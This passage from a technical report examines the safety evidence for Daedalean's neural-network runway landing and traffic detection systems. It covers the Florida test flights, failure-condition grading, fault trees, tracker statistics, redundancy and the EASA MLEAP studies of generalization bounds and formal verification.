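The cautious choice of σ makes up for much of this. If the true σ is at most 0.9, slightly above the highest limit in the study's results, the corrected margin is only about 0.02. However, the study derived those limits by assuming independent, normal errors, so they need the same correction first. Errors may also stay correlated for longer on new images. On one validation approach at Buochs, τ was 6 seconds for the inclination angle but 0.6 seconds for the left-right angle.

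A faster camera would not help much. Balduzzi and colleagues note that at 30 frames a second, a million images would take only nine hours to record, but the images would be less varied. If the errors still persist for three seconds, those images are equivalent to only about 11,000 independent ones. Flying for longer and labelling fewer images would make more sense. Labelling one frame every three seconds would preserve most of the information in 46 hours of recordings, and 20 annotators could do it in about two working days.

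Balduzzi and colleagues propose that a complete analysis could include the correlation between errors in its calculations, use a filter designed for correlated errors, or look for the cause of the correlation, particularly where the four networks agree.

### Counting runways instead of frames

These corrections still treat separate approaches to the same runway as independent. The biased errors on unfamiliar runways suggest that each runway can have its own offset, which persists across repeated landings.

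Suppose these offsets vary between runways with a standard deviation of 0.3 in normalized error. With k randomly chosen runways, they alone give a margin of about

5.76 × 0.3 / √k.

Daedalean's real images came from 14 airports. With one runway at each, the margin would be 0.46, whether the company recorded a thousand frames per runway or a million. Reducing it to 0.029 would take about 3,600 runways. The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, because the study does not report how much the mean error varied from runway to runway. Engineers could estimate this variation by calculating the mean error for each runway separately. They would learn more about performance at a new airport from that estimate than from another million frames of familiar ones.

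The number of runways matters less if the company makes a narrower claim. It could restrict the system to a list of runways and test it on enough separate approaches to each. The guarantee would then depend on the number of approaches to each runway. The company could leave a runway with biased errors off the list, as long as the system gave no guidance there.

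## What the Florida landing flights showed

On 31 March 2021, Daedalean demonstrated a prototype of the landing system on two flights in Florida, with about twenty approaches to five runways. The system gave usable guidance on most approaches, including some at an airport that was not in its training data. It also lost track of runways in hard turns, failed to pick out one of several parallel runways, and on two approaches gave wrong guidance because it was tracking something outside the runway.

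### The aircraft, the runways and the criteria

Daedalean mounted the camera under the right wing of a Cessna 182. Avidyne, an avionics manufacturer that was developing products with Daedalean, provided the aircraft and the pilot. Two FAA observers watched the output on a tablet in the cabin, and colleagues on the ground followed by video call. The table lists the runways and the number of test approaches from Balduzzi and colleagues' main account.

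| Runway | Width | Approaches in the training data | Test approaches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sebastian 10 | 23 m | 25 | 4 on the first flight |
| Vero Beach 12L | 23 m | None | 4 on the first flight |
| Vero Beach 12R | 32 m | None | 3 on the second flight |
| Sebastian 23 | 23 m | 2 | 7 on the second flight |
| Melbourne 9L | 46 m | 4 | Final landing of each flight |

These add up to 20 approaches, or 18 without the two final landings. The study's summary gives 18. The appendix plots 20, but it has eleven on the first flight and nine on the second, while the main account has nine on the first and eleven on the second. The appendix also labels all nine plots from the second flight as Vero Beach 12R, so the runway where some of the failures happened is uncertain.

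The observers judged whether the outline the system drew on the camera picture matched the runway. They also noted how far away the system detected the runway and whether it then lost track of it, and checked that the guidance seemed reasonable and agreed with Avidyne's cockpit display. They had no numerical pass mark. Balduzzi and colleagues argue that if the outline looks right, the calculated position must be right too, provided the database is correct. This is only roughly true, because at long range an error of one pixel, which nobody would notice on a tablet, can shift the calculated distance by tens of metres.

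The prototype differed from the system the rest of the study analyses. Its computer was slower than the planned one and used a graphics processor, the type of chip Daedalean wanted to avoid in its certified products. The out-of-distribution monitor was switched off. The networks ran without quantization or pruning, so the flights could not show how much those changes would reduce accuracy. Guidance continued to touchdown, but the evaluation covers only distances between 2 and 0.3 nautical miles.

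### Accuracy compared with GPS

Balduzzi and colleagues describe one approach in full, the first to runway 10 at Sebastian, on a 4° glide slope. Guidance began 1.9 nautical miles from the runway and stayed within 0.3° of the GPS measurements for most of the approach. The Kalman filter's estimates were considerably less uncertain than the network's raw output.

The GPS position was uncertain by about 10 metres. The system measures vertical deviation as an angle from a point 1,000 metres beyond the start of the runway, so 0.3° corresponds to a height of about 25 metres at 2 nautical miles and 8 metres at 0.3 nautical miles. GPS was therefore too imprecise to confirm an accuracy of 0.3° over the last part of the approach. Daedalean corrected the GPS heights using the altitude at touchdown, which removes a constant error in height but not a sideways error. On a runway 23 metres wide, a sideways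 error of 10 metres is almost the distance from the centreline to the edge.

Balduzzi and colleagues report good performance on all three approaches to Vero Beach 12R, although the sun shone into the camera and the pilot made hard turns on one of them. The system also performed well on an 8° approach to Melbourne, at the steep end of its operating limits. The Vero Beach result is encouraging, given how much larger the network's errors were on unfamiliar runways in the recorded images. However, the study does not compare average errors in flight between familiar and unfamiliar runways, so a moderate bias at Vero Beach could have gone unnoticed.

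Daedalean's chief executive, Luuk van Dijk, also said that the system had spotted an unfamiliar runway from almost 5 kilometres away, according to AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* (2022). That is farther than the 3.7 kilometres at which guidance should begin. But spotting a runway is the first network's task, so the sighting doesn't show how accurately the second network measures the runway.

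### Runways lost or not found

On the second and fourth approaches of the first flight, the pilot deliberately swerved quickly. The system lost the runway and found it again after a few seconds. This happened because the computer was slow and could search for the runway only every 1.4 seconds, while the camera took about eight pictures in that time. Between searches, the software used the rotation of the picture to estimate where the runway had moved. If an aircraft turns at 10° a second, the runway moves 14° across the view between searches. This is about sixteen times the apparent width of a 30-metre runway 2,000 metres away, so a small error in the estimate can put the runway outside the crop.

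The appendix records the same failure on two approaches of the second flight. Balduzzi and colleagues expect faster hardware to make it highly unlikely, which is plausible, but these flights did not test it. Daedalean was less candid in its publicity. Future Transport News' *Land Safely! Daedalean’s Visual Landing System* (2021) accompanied a video of eight of the landings. It described the sharp manoeuvres as attempts to make the system lose the runway and declared that "VLS [the visual landing system] won".

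On two of the four approaches to Vero Beach 12L, several runways were in the camera's view, and a parallel one appeared before the target. The system never established a track on the target, and its estimates were so uncertain that it gave no guidance. This is a fairly safe way to fail when the pilot can see the runway. The prototype lacked a step that the finished product should have, in which the pilot or another system chooses between parallel runways. In the advisory version, the pilot would confirm which runway to use.

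Evening light reduced the distance at which guidance began. On the first of the seven approaches to Sebastian 23, it began at 1.4 nautical miles instead of the expected 2. The distance shrank as the light faded but stayed above 1 nautical mile. The system still gave useful guidance on the last of these approaches, when the runway was barely visible in the camera picture. At the final landing in Melbourne, it found no runway. The FAA pilots said they could see the runway in evening conditions when the system did not detect it.

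The camera was probably part of the cause. It had a fixed aperture and a maximum exposure of 5 milliseconds, so its pictures were darker than the view from the cockpit. The stated operating limits require the sun to be more than 5° above the horizon, which excludes both the failure at Melbourne and the successful approaches after sunset. But a pilot cannot tell from the view outside when the picture is too dark for the network, so the system needs to check the brightness itself. That check should be done by the monitor that was switched off.

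### Wrong distances and false runways

On the first approach to Vero Beach 12R, the system slightly underestimated both the distance to the runway and the height above it because the database had the wrong runway width. The glide slope angle stayed within 0.3° of the GPS value. If the database gave a width of 30 metres for this 32-metre runway, an aircraft 3,000 metres away and 210 metres up would appear to be 2,813 metres away and 197 metres up. Both figures would be about 6% too small, so their ratio, and therefore the 4° angle, would not change. A pilot who checked only the glide slope indicator would not notice the error.

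While the aircraft was cruising between airports, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges, which looked like the two ends of a runway. The tracker accepts an object only after several consecutive detections, which should prevent many false detections. This helps less with a river that resembles a runway, because the resemblance persists from one picture to the next. If the network instead made false detections independently in 1% of pictures, the probability of five in a row would be one in ten billion. Balduzzi and colleagues attribute the false runways on these flights mainly to a lack of training data and to a detection threshold chosen to favour finding every real runway. They expect the runway database to help as well, since the finished system can reject objects that are far from any known runway.

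On the sixth and eighth approaches of the second flight, the system tracked something outside the runway and gave wrong guidance. Balduzzi and colleagues do not identify the object, and they mention this failure, the most serious one, only in the appendix captions. According to the appendix, both approaches were to Vero Beach 12R, where, according to the main account, the system performed well every time.

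According to the appendix, a later version with the out-of-distribution monitor easily recognises this situation and gives no guidance. This is good evidence that the monitor addresses the fault, but weaker evidence that it would handle other objects. Daedalean chose the monitor's threshold using false detections collected in flight, which may have included the ones from Florida.

### What about twenty approaches can prove

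Even 18 approaches without a failure would show, at 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 15% of approaches fail. The actual record is worse, with wrong guidance on two of the 20 plotted approaches. If those 20 were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 28%. They were not a random sample, because the pilot made some of them difficult on purpose and flew others after sunset. The failure rate in normal service could therefore be much lower, but these flights are not enough to establish that.

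The Florida flights are also weak evidence of how the system would perform at new airports. The only two unfamiliar runways lie side by side at Vero Beach, in the part of Florida where Daedalean had collected training images. Even perfect results at two randomly chosen runways would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with the system failing at up to 78% of all runways.

The flights were much more useful for finding causes. The failures above came from the slow computer, the choice between runways, the database, the camera's exposure and the network that searches for runways. None began in the runway extractor, the network for which Balduzzi and colleagues calculated their statistical guarantee. The tests on recorded images started with a crop that already contained the right runway, so they could not have revealed most of these faults. A better guarantee for the extractor would not have prevented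 any of them, so the safety analysis has to include the parts around the extractor. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore built fault trees for two of the failures.

However, the flights do not rule out small errors in the extractor's measurements, because the reference was uncertain by 10 metres and observers judged outlines by eye.

### Later flight trials

Most later published results concern the traffic system. In July 2021, Future Transport News' *Daedalean's Visual Traffic Detection System in Work* reported that the system tracked more than 95% of all intruding aircraft, but did not describe how Daedalean had chosen the encounters. Aerospace Testing International reports that PilotEye, the version developed with Avidyne, has a detection range of 2 miles for a Cessna 172 and a few hundred yards for a small drone. A range alone is hard to interpret because it could be the system's usual detection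 distance or the longest it has achieved.

The helicopter manufacturer Leonardo ran a more informative trial at Świdnik in Poland from July to September 2023, according to HeliHub's *Leonardo and Daedalean complete flight testing of AI navigation capabilities* (2024). Leonardo's engineers installed the equipment on two helicopters, one mainly white and the other black, and flew them towards each other, across each other's path and one behind the other. In the head-on and crossing tests, they varied whether the other helicopter appeared against the sky or the ground. The trial therefore tested differences in colour and background, which the traffic system's stated operating limits do not specify.

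The system detected the other aircraft in more than 90% of over 50 encounters, according to *A Deep Dive into Leonardo's Tests of Daedalean's OmniX*, an article by Daedalean in Future Transport News. It detected most objects within 2.5 nautical miles in less than two seconds. It never had trouble detecting aircraft against the sky, but detection against the ground depended on the light and on the helicopter's colour and angle. Tracking was continuous when one helicopter followed the other at 0.4 to 1.2 nautical miles.

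At a closing speed of 200 knots, detection at 2.5 nautical miles leaves 45 seconds before the aircraft meet. In the head-on tests, however, that range came from the system's own distance readings, so any error in those readings affects the reported range. There were also few encounters. If the system detected 46 of 50 aircraft, for example, its true miss rate in similar encounters could be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. The article gives no figure for false alarms, so readers cannot tell whether Daedalean achieved the detection rate by accepting many of them.

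Leonardo also tested landing guidance that used a downward-facing camera to locate a two-metre square marker on the ground, similar to a QR code. The pilot flew over the marker or descended towards it from 50 feet. The engineers found the guidance useful, especially in a high hover, when the pilot can see little beneath the helicopter. A marker designed for computer vision is much easier to recognise than an unfamiliar runway, so this trial adds little to the evidence from Florida.

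In 2024, Eclipse Aerospace began flying Daedalean's equipment on the Eclipse 550, a small twin-engine jet, with a camera in the nose for both traffic detection and landing guidance. In *Eclipse Tests Daedalean's AI-Based Visual Awareness System*, Warwick calls this the first use of the technology beyond light helicopters and general aviation aircraft. The tests were still at an early stage that October, according to AIN's *Eclipse Aerospace Flight Tests Daedalean Visual Awareness System* (2024).

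## From errors per image to failures per flight

Aviation rules limit the rate of dangerous failures per flight hour, whereas tests of a network measure its errors per image. To estimate the failure rate from the errors per image, engineers have to consider the software that processes the network's output, the position of the aircraft, and whether a pilot or another instrument would notice a mistake.

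At six images a second, the landing system processes 21,600 images an hour. A major failure condition in a light single-engine aeroplane may occur at most 10⁻⁴ times per flight hour. One misread image rarely matters, but if each counted as such a failure, the network could misread only one image in 216 million. The system gives guidance over 1.7 nautical miles, which takes about 68 seconds at 90 knots, and it processes about 400 images in that time. A network that misreads 2% of images will misread about eight on each approach. The danger depends on how wrong those eight estimates are and whether they occur separately or in a row.

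EASA's 2024 guidance suggests steps for the conversion. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026) applies them to a system that helps helicopter pilots line up with a runway. Developers list the ways the learned component can fail and choose a measure of error. They translate the measured error into a probability of failure, add a margin for the generalization gap, and work out how downstream software changes the result. They also study the largest errors separately. The steps include no formula for the translation, and EASA warns that the measured errors are only averages.

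Dalla Corte therefore proposes counting only errors that are large enough to be dangerous:

exceedance rate = number of outputs with an error above τ / number of outputs,

where τ is a safety threshold. If τ is 10 metres, a network that is wrong by 40.5 metres on 1% of images and by 0.5 metres on the rest has an exceedance rate of 1%, however harmless its average error looks.

For a component whose worst failure is major, the proposed limit on the measured rate of unacceptable outputs is 5% minus the margin for generalization. With 50,000 independent samples, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about one percentage point at the required confidence of 99.99%, so the limit is 4%. This does not yet give a probability per flight hour. The helicopter system samples its sensors five times a second. If it produces an output each time, a rate of 5% means an unacceptable output every four seconds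 on average. Dalla Corte intends the limit to work alongside monitors and fallback functions, and leaves the probability per flight hour to future work.

### What a failure of the landing system would do

Balduzzi and colleagues list failure conditions for three functions of the landing system: detecting the runway, giving guidance and monitoring the system itself. The table shows how they grade the conditions for guidance and monitoring.

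| Failure | Advice to a pilot | Fully autonomous aircraft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guidance lost, with a warning | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance lost, without a warning | Minor | Hazardous |
| Wrong guidance, with a warning | Minor | Minor |
| Wrong guidance, without a warning | Major | Catastrophic |
| Monitoring lost | Major | Catastrophic |

The advisory system works only in daylight and good visibility, so a pilot who loses guidance can land by eye. Wrong guidance without a warning is more serious because it may look right at first, but Balduzzi and colleagues expect the pilot to notice the error by looking outside. An autonomous aircraft has no pilot to catch the error and could fly into the ground.

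These grades determine the design assurance levels. When the system advises a pilot, guidance and monitoring get level C and runway detection gets level D. In an autonomous aircraft, guidance and monitoring rise to level A, but detection stays at D. Level A is stricter than the FAA's scheme for light single-engine aeroplanes, which requires only level C even for a catastrophic failure condition. Balduzzi and colleagues include the autonomous case only as an example, since it was outside the scope of their study.

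Level D for detection is hard to justify in an autonomous aircraft. A pilot can reject a false runway by looking at a small picture of it, whereas an autonomous aircraft may follow guidance towards it. The runway database would rule out objects far from any airport, but not a road or taxiway beside the real runway. The list of failure conditions for autonomous flight includes failing to detect runways but not detecting a false one.

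### What a missed aircraft would do

For the traffic system, Cima and colleagues grade many failures according to whether another aircraft is on a collision course at the time.

| Failure | No aircraft on a collision course | Aircraft on a collision course |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice to a pilot: detection lost or misleading, without a warning | Major | Hazardous |
| Autonomous: detection lost, with a warning | Minor | Hazardous |
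| Autonomous: detection lost, without a warning | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

If the system warns the pilot that it has failed, the failure condition is minor. Misleading detections in an autonomous aircraft are always catastrophic, because the aircraft might pitch down close to the ground to avoid something that isn't there. Even false alarms can be a major failure condition. The system should suppress its alerts below 300 feet, since vehicles and aircraft on the ground could otherwise set them off while the crew is busy taking off or landing.

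The grades for pilot advice assume that pilots keep looking for traffic as carefully as they would without the system. If pilots come to rely on the display, an undetected failure becomes more dangerous than its grade suggests. The grades do not count air traffic control as a safeguard, since it may not be available in the airspace where the system operates. For autonomous aircraft, they also do not count other collision-avoidance equipment.

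To calculate the probability of the worst cases, engineers need to know how often another aircraft is on a collision course. Suppose this happens once in 10,000 flight hours, and the system is out of action without warning 1% of the time. If the two are independent, they coincide once in a million flight hours. The encounter rate has to come from traffic data, not from tests of the network.

EASA and Daedalean removed the traffic system's fault tree, its tracker calculations and its assurance levels from the public version of the second joint report. The public text gives only a general rule. The network, tracker and out-of-distribution monitor should together have a "high (relative)" assurance level, and adding an external safety monitor should not lower it.

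Daedalean and Avidyne planned to certify their traffic product, PilotEye, at level C, according to Future Transport News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness*. In the FAA's scheme, level C is enough for a hazardous failure condition in a light single-engine aeroplane, but a commuter aeroplane needs level B.

### A fault tree for wrong guidance

A fault tree starts with a failure condition and works back to its causes. If two events must both happen to produce a failure, engineers multiply their probabilities, provided the events are independent. If any one of several rare events is enough, they add the probabilities.

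Balduzzi and colleagues drew a tree for wrong landing guidance without a warning, which requires both wrong guidance and a failure to indicate it. They list four ways in which the guidance can go wrong:

- The system extrapolates the runway's position because the detector has not found the runway in enough consecutive images.
- The database has the wrong runway dimensions.
- The crew selects the wrong runway.
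- The system tracks an object that is not a runway.

The published tree has no probabilities, but invented ones show how the calculation would work. If each of the four causes occurs once in 1,000 approaches, the guidance is wrong on about four approaches in 1,000. If the monitor independently misses one such case in 100, the pilot gets wrong guidance without a warning on about four approaches in 100,000. With one approach per flight hour, this is below the limit of 10⁻⁴ for a major failure condition in a light single-engine aeroplane.

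However, a monitor that checks images cannot detect a wrong width in the database, because the image is normal. That cause alone would produce wrong guidance without a warning once in 1,000 approaches, ten times the limit. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the monitor can detect each cause, so engineers have to check the causes one by one.

The tree also has no branch for when the system tracks the right runway but the runway extractor measures it wrongly. The study's statistical guarantee concerns this kind of error, so engineers have nowhere in the tree to enter it. Balduzzi and colleagues chose two failure conditions that had appeared in the Florida flights, and say that a full development would analyse every failure condition.

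### How misses add up to a lost runway

The tracker starts following a runway after several consecutive detections and drops it after several consecutive misses. With these rules, one can calculate how errors on single images affect the system's output. Balduzzi and colleagues consider a detector that misses the runway in 10% of images and a five-minute track of 1,800 images. They assume the misses are independent.

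The chance of k misses in a row is then 0.1ᵏ. A run of misses can begin at almost any of the 1,800 images, provided the detector found the runway in the image before. The chance of losing the runway at least once is therefore about

1,800 × 0.9 × 0.1ᵏ.

If the tracker declares the runway lost after five misses, the chance of a loss is 0.016, or about one loss every five hours of tracking. If it waits for ten misses, the chance falls to 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, but the system may rely on extrapolation for about 1.7 seconds instead of 0.8 before it reports the loss.

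Similar calculations give the time needed to start tracking a runway and the chance of tracking a false one. With a miss rate of 5% and five detections required, the tracker needs 5.8 images on average, or just under a second, to start following a runway. The chance that n random false detections in a row fall in the same small part of the picture is at most (A × p)ⁿ, where p is the false detection rate and A is that part's share of the picture. If both are 1% and n is five, the bound is 10⁻²⁰. The formula does not cover objects that keep looking like a runway, such as the river on the Florida flights. Balduzzi and colleagues treat these as systematic errors that better data should remove.

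Misses may also persist, for example while the sun shines into the camera. The next table keeps the miss rate at 10% but changes how the misses cluster. The first row gives the study's results, and the other two are illustrative calculations made for this report.

| Pattern of misses | Runway lost after five misses | Runway lost after ten misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 1.6% | 0.000016% |
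| After a miss, the chance of missing the next image is 50% | More than 99% | About 16% |
| Misses come only in blocks of three seconds | 99.997% | 99.997% |

In the last row, five minutes contain 100 blocks of 18 images each, and the detector has a 10% chance of missing the runway throughout any given block. One missed block is enough to exceed either threshold. The probability of at least one missed block is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, so the system is almost certain to lose the runway.

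This case is deliberately extreme. The persistence of about three seconds was measured for the runway extractor, not the detector, and real misses would not form such neat blocks. The middle row is much milder. Its misses persist for less than half a second, by the measure applied to the extractor's errors, yet ten in a row are still about a million times more likely than if misses were independent. The figure of 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence. Balduzzi and colleagues made that assumption for simplicity and say that a complete assessment would include correlations.

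### Passing the errors through the filter

Wrong guidance requires a different calculation, because the size of each error matters as well as how often errors occur. Balduzzi and colleagues first calculated how small errors in the extractor's six outputs change the calculated position. When the aircraft is lined up with the runway and less than a kilometre away, these errors have little effect on its calculated distance, altitude or glide slope. When it is far to one side, an error in the left-right angle has a much larger effect on the lateral deviation. Daedalean had few images of steep approaches far to one side, so the network had little training data for part of the region where the calculation is most sensitive.

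They then simulated complete approaches. For each moment of an approach, the program calculates the six numbers that a perfect network would give and adds random errors drawn from the distribution established for the real network. It converts the results into a position, passes that position through the Kalman filter and compares the output with the true position. Engineers can repeat this as often as they like without flying or labelling any images.

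The published simulation covers two approaches, each starting three kilometres from the runway. One is straight, with a 3° glide slope. The other swings about 200 metres to each side, with a glide slope between 4.5° and 5.5°. The team ran each approach 20 times with no filter, with a two-second moving average and with the Kalman filter. Without a filter, the position estimates were noisy, especially on the curved approach. The moving average reduced the noise but left some outliers. The Kalman filter reduced the noise considerably and produced no large outliers.

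Twenty successful runs of an approach show, at 95% confidence, only that the filter fails on fewer than about 14% of such runs. Balduzzi and colleagues present the two approaches as an illustration. They want a full analysis to use very many random approaches, report the largest errors as well as the averages, and check that the true position stays within the uncertainty that the filter predicts. Computing time is unlikely to be an obstacle, since about 30,000 runs without a failure would be enough to show, at the same confidence, that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁴ per approach.

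Running the simulation more times would not correct wrong assumptions about the errors. The simulation draws each image's errors independently, which makes any filter look effective. Averaging 12 independent errors over two seconds reduces their typical size by a factor of about 3.5, but the same average hardly reduces an error that persists for three seconds. The simulation also draws its errors from normal distributions, so it will almost never produce the rare, very large errors that matter most for safety.

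The scale of the errors is uncertain too. The study's distributions describe errors divided by the network's predicted standard deviation, and Balduzzi and colleagues do not explain how they converted these values back into pixels and degrees. A better simulation would replay whole sequences of errors recorded on real approaches, including approaches to unfamiliar runways. This would preserve the errors' size, bias and persistence but require many more recorded approaches.

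### Can the rest of the system make up for the network?

Aircraft designers rarely rely on a single component. If three independent channels each fail once in 1,000 landings, all three fail together once in a billion landings. On this view, redundancy and monitoring can make the system reliable enough without proof that the network itself is nearly perfect.

Paul and colleagues use such an architecture in a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centreline after touchdown. The system has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, each with its own neural network and a filter for unsuitable images. A flight computer combines the three results. They class a failure of the combined system as catastrophic and assign it level A.

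The multiplication is wrong if the same conditions affect all three channels. Suppose each channel works perfectly on the 99% of landings made in clear air but fails on a tenth of those made in haze. Its overall failure rate is still one in 1,000. Even if the three channels fail independently of each other in haze, they all fail together once in 100,000 landings, which is 10,000 times as often as multiplying their overall failure rates would predict. Under EASA's guidance, developers who duplicate a function to make it more reliable should check that the duplicates have uncorrelated errors, as Dalla Corte notes.

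The example system gives reason to expect such a shared weakness. Paul and colleagues examined a network trained on simulated images from morning, afternoon, night and overcast conditions. Its combined squared error was 15.7 at night, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 in the three daytime conditions, and darkness affects all three cameras at once. The images came from one simulated camera on the right wing, at one runway, so they cannot be used to estimate how often three networks would fail together.

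A monitor that works differently from the network protects better. Cima and colleagues discuss ASTM F3269-17, an industry standard for unmanned aircraft in which a simple, trusted monitor watches a complex function and switches to a safe backup when necessary. An appendix applies the scheme to a human pilot, with a monitor that keeps the aircraft from flying into terrain. EASA did not recognise the standard as an acceptable means of compliance.

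Cima and colleagues object to relying on this arrangement for several reasons. A safe backup may not exist. A taxiing aircraft can stop, for example, but stopping on a runway may be dangerous. Switching between systems can introduce new faults. A monitor that recognises every dangerous situation may need to be as complex as the network, in which case they would rather improve the network. Even a perfect monitor only detects the network's failures and does not make them less frequent.

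These objections are weaker for landing than for traffic detection. If the guidance appears unreliable at 500 feet, the aircraft can usually abandon the approach and climb away. Satellite navigation can also show that the system is following a river. This check would be largely independent, because the landing system's Kalman filter uses only images.

But such a check cannot detect every dangerous error. The satellite positions on the Florida flights were uncertain by about 10 metres, almost half the width of the narrower runways there, and a monitor would have to tolerate differences of at least that size. Satellite navigation could therefore catch gross errors during the approach, but separate evidence would still be needed that the camera system is accurate near the ground.

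The system's out-of-distribution monitor cannot reduce a failure rate of one in 1,000 approaches to one in a million either, because that requires a factor of 1,000. If the monitor's test contained equal numbers of false and real runways, it accepted about 1.4% of the false ones, so it would reduce failures of that kind by a factor of about 70.

Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that, for an autonomous aircraft, only an independent monitor or cross-check can reduce the danger of undetected wrong guidance, but they do not design one.

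Missed aircraft are harder to guard against. A monitor can detect that the sun is blinding the camera, but it can detect a missed aircraft only by finding that aircraft independently. A receiver that picks up other aircraft's transmissions cannot find a glider that transmits nothing. Radar could, but it would be a second complete detection system. Without such a system, the pilot's own lookout is the only protection against a missed glider.

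## What later studies of the same methods found

Later studies support the FAA study's choice to base its guarantee on held-out images rather than on the network's complexity. They found no single tool that can establish that a dataset is complete, and they reported difficulties in proving properties of networks that process images. None tested Daedalean's own networks.

### The MLEAP project

EASA managed the largest of these studies, MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), which ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million from the European Union. It aimed to find concrete means of compliance for learning assurance. Three organisations did the work: Airbus Protect, a risk-management subsidiary of Airbus; LNE, the French national metrology laboratory; and the software company Numalis. The results are in *Machine Learning Application Approval* (MLEAP Consortium, 2024). Daedalean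 took no part, so this is a more independent check than the FAA study, although Numalis sells a tool for formal analysis, one of the methods the study assessed.

The consortium tried methods on small public datasets first, then on three aviation tasks:

- transcribing air traffic controllers' spoken instructions with at most 10% of the words wrong;
- finding dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft with 95% accuracy;
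- reproducing ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones that looks up its advice in tables with about 600 million entries.

The damage detector is the closest of the three to Daedalean's systems because it works on photographs. It reached about 62% on dents and 41% on lightning damage, according to the MLEAP Consortium's slides, *MLEAP Stakeholders Day Conference* (2024). Airbus's speech model did very well on recordings from the few French airports that supplied its training data, but poorly on those from elsewhere. Daedalean's landing network had the same weakness on unfamiliar runways.

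### Tools for checking data

The consortium collected more than 80 methods for judging data and chose about 20 for testing. None measures completeness or representativeness directly, and all need an expert to interpret the result.

The consortium added altered copies of photographs to the damage dataset. One method reduces each image to a few numbers and plots it as a point. With the copies, the cloud of points became denser but covered a smaller area. The consortium interpreted this as better completeness and worse representativeness, but by its own definitions, a smaller area looks more like a loss of completeness. A second method recorded which parts of the network responded to the test images. The pattern was the same with and without the altered copies, so the consortium concluded that the network had learned nothing from them.

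Simpler checks gave clearer answers. Cleanlab, a free program, flagged 284 of 3,659 training photographs of dents as blurred. Developers can compare this result with a stated limit on sharpness, like the one for the landing system. The dataset had only 28 training photographs and three test photographs of lightning damage. A network with a perfect score on those three could still fail on up to 63% of such photographs, at 95% confidence.

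The consortium also studied how many altered images to use. It added slightly rotated and shifted copies to the 60,000 training pictures in FashionMNIST, a public collection of small pictures of clothing. The average error on unaltered test pictures fell until there were about 40,000 copies, then rose. Daedalean used roughly 500 altered samples for each original image, which does not necessarily conflict with this result, because the best number depends on the task and the kind of alteration. But developers cannot assume that more altered images will help, so they have to measure the effect on unaltered ones. Daedalean's separate validation sets made this possible.

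### Complexity bounds on aviation networks

The consortium updated the first joint report's survey of generalization bounds and calculated nine of the bounds for six networks on FashionMNIST, a set of images of ten kinds of clothing. It measured error as the negative logarithm of the probability that a network gives to the right answer, so random guessing has an error of ln 10, or about 2.3. The measured gap between training and test error was at most 0.4, but the smallest bound on the gap for any network was 1.2.

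The consortium then redesigned one network to improve its bounds, reducing it to about 425,000 weights. One bound fell from 14.4 to 0.8. Added to a training error of about 0.2, the new bound limits the average error to 1.0, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of e⁻¹, or 37%. The measured accuracy fell from 91% to 89%.

Held-out pictures can provide a much better guarantee. The standard FashionMNIST test set has 10,000 pictures. Suppose a team had compared 100 networks on them, without using those pictures to create the networks. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 95% confidence, no network's true accuracy is below its measured accuracy by more than

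√[ln(100/0.05) / (2 × 10,000)] ≈ 0.02.

The redesigned network would then have a guaranteed accuracy of about 87%.

The consortium's list included a bound of this kind, based on validation data and the number of candidate networks. The consortium dismissed it as vacuous, reasoning that there are infinitely many candidates. But, as in the calculation above, a team needs to count only the networks it compares. The consortium also considered the simple test-set formula, but objected that a tolerance of 0.0001 at 99% confidence requires 265 million examples. At the same confidence, a tolerance of 0.01 requires only about 26,500.

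For the aviation tasks, the consortium calculated four of the complexity bounds. The table shows the smallest for each task.

| Task | Weights | Smallest bound before training | Smallest bound after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speech transcription | 310 million | 810 | 7 |
| Dent detection | 7 million | 2,250 | 15 |
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 in each of 45 networks | 0.02 | 0.008 |

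The bounds for the first two tasks are useless. The bounds for collision avoidance are tight because the networks are tiny and each was trained on more than 13 million examples. But they are least needed there, since engineers can instead compare the networks with all 600 million entries in the tables.

Even there, a small average error does not guarantee good advice. Each network scores five possible instructions, and the drone follows the one with the best score. The consortium notes that the scores can be very close. If the best two differ by 1%, errors of just over half a percent in opposite directions can reverse their order.

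EASA called generalization a "key enabler" for more critical systems. In the conference slides, it concluded that the methods tried on the small datasets did not provide satisfactory bounds and that researchers should investigate others. This conclusion applies to complexity bounds, so it does not undermine the FAA study's use of held-out data.

The results further weaken the case for using complexity bounds as an additional check. A developer choosing among three FashionMNIST networks of the same type would have picked the smallest based on the bounds, but one with more than six times as many weights based on the validation results.

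### What proof can and cannot establish

Formal methods can prove that a property holds for every input in a defined set, including inputs nobody has recorded, whereas sampling only estimates how often it holds. EASA and Collins Aerospace studied these methods in a project called ForMuLA, whose report was published in 2023. Its example was a network that uses vibration measurements to estimate how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. Engineers can state in advance the properties such a network should have. A tiny change in the measurements should not change the estimate much, and signs of greater wear should not lengthen the predicted life.

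The MLEAP report, by Galibert and colleagues, states that its experiments confirmed and extended ForMuLA's findings. According to the report, the main limitation is that most proofs for large networks apply only to small regions around particular inputs.

One MLEAP experiment shows how small these regions can be. The network recognised craters in greyscale images from the Rosetta space mission with more than 95% accuracy. For each of 1,312 images, the consortium tried to prove that the network's answer would stay the same if every pixel value changed by at most one. The better of two methods succeeded for 1,212 images, or 92%. When the values could change by up to two, it succeeded for only 157, or 12%.

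A proof can fail even when the network is stable, because these methods calculate with ranges of values that can become wider than the true ranges. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and a network calculates x − x. The answer is always 0, but a method that treats the two terms as unrelated gets a range from −2 to 2. More advanced methods track some of the connections between values, but they still lose precision from layer to layer. The consortium left open whether the drop to 12% came from the method or from a real weakness in the network.

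Random sampling could not settle the question either. If each pixel in a 128-by-128 grey image can go up by one, go down by one or stay the same, there are 3¹⁶³⁸⁴ possible images, a number with more than 7,800 digits. Sampling can show that few of them change the network's answer, but it cannot show that none do.

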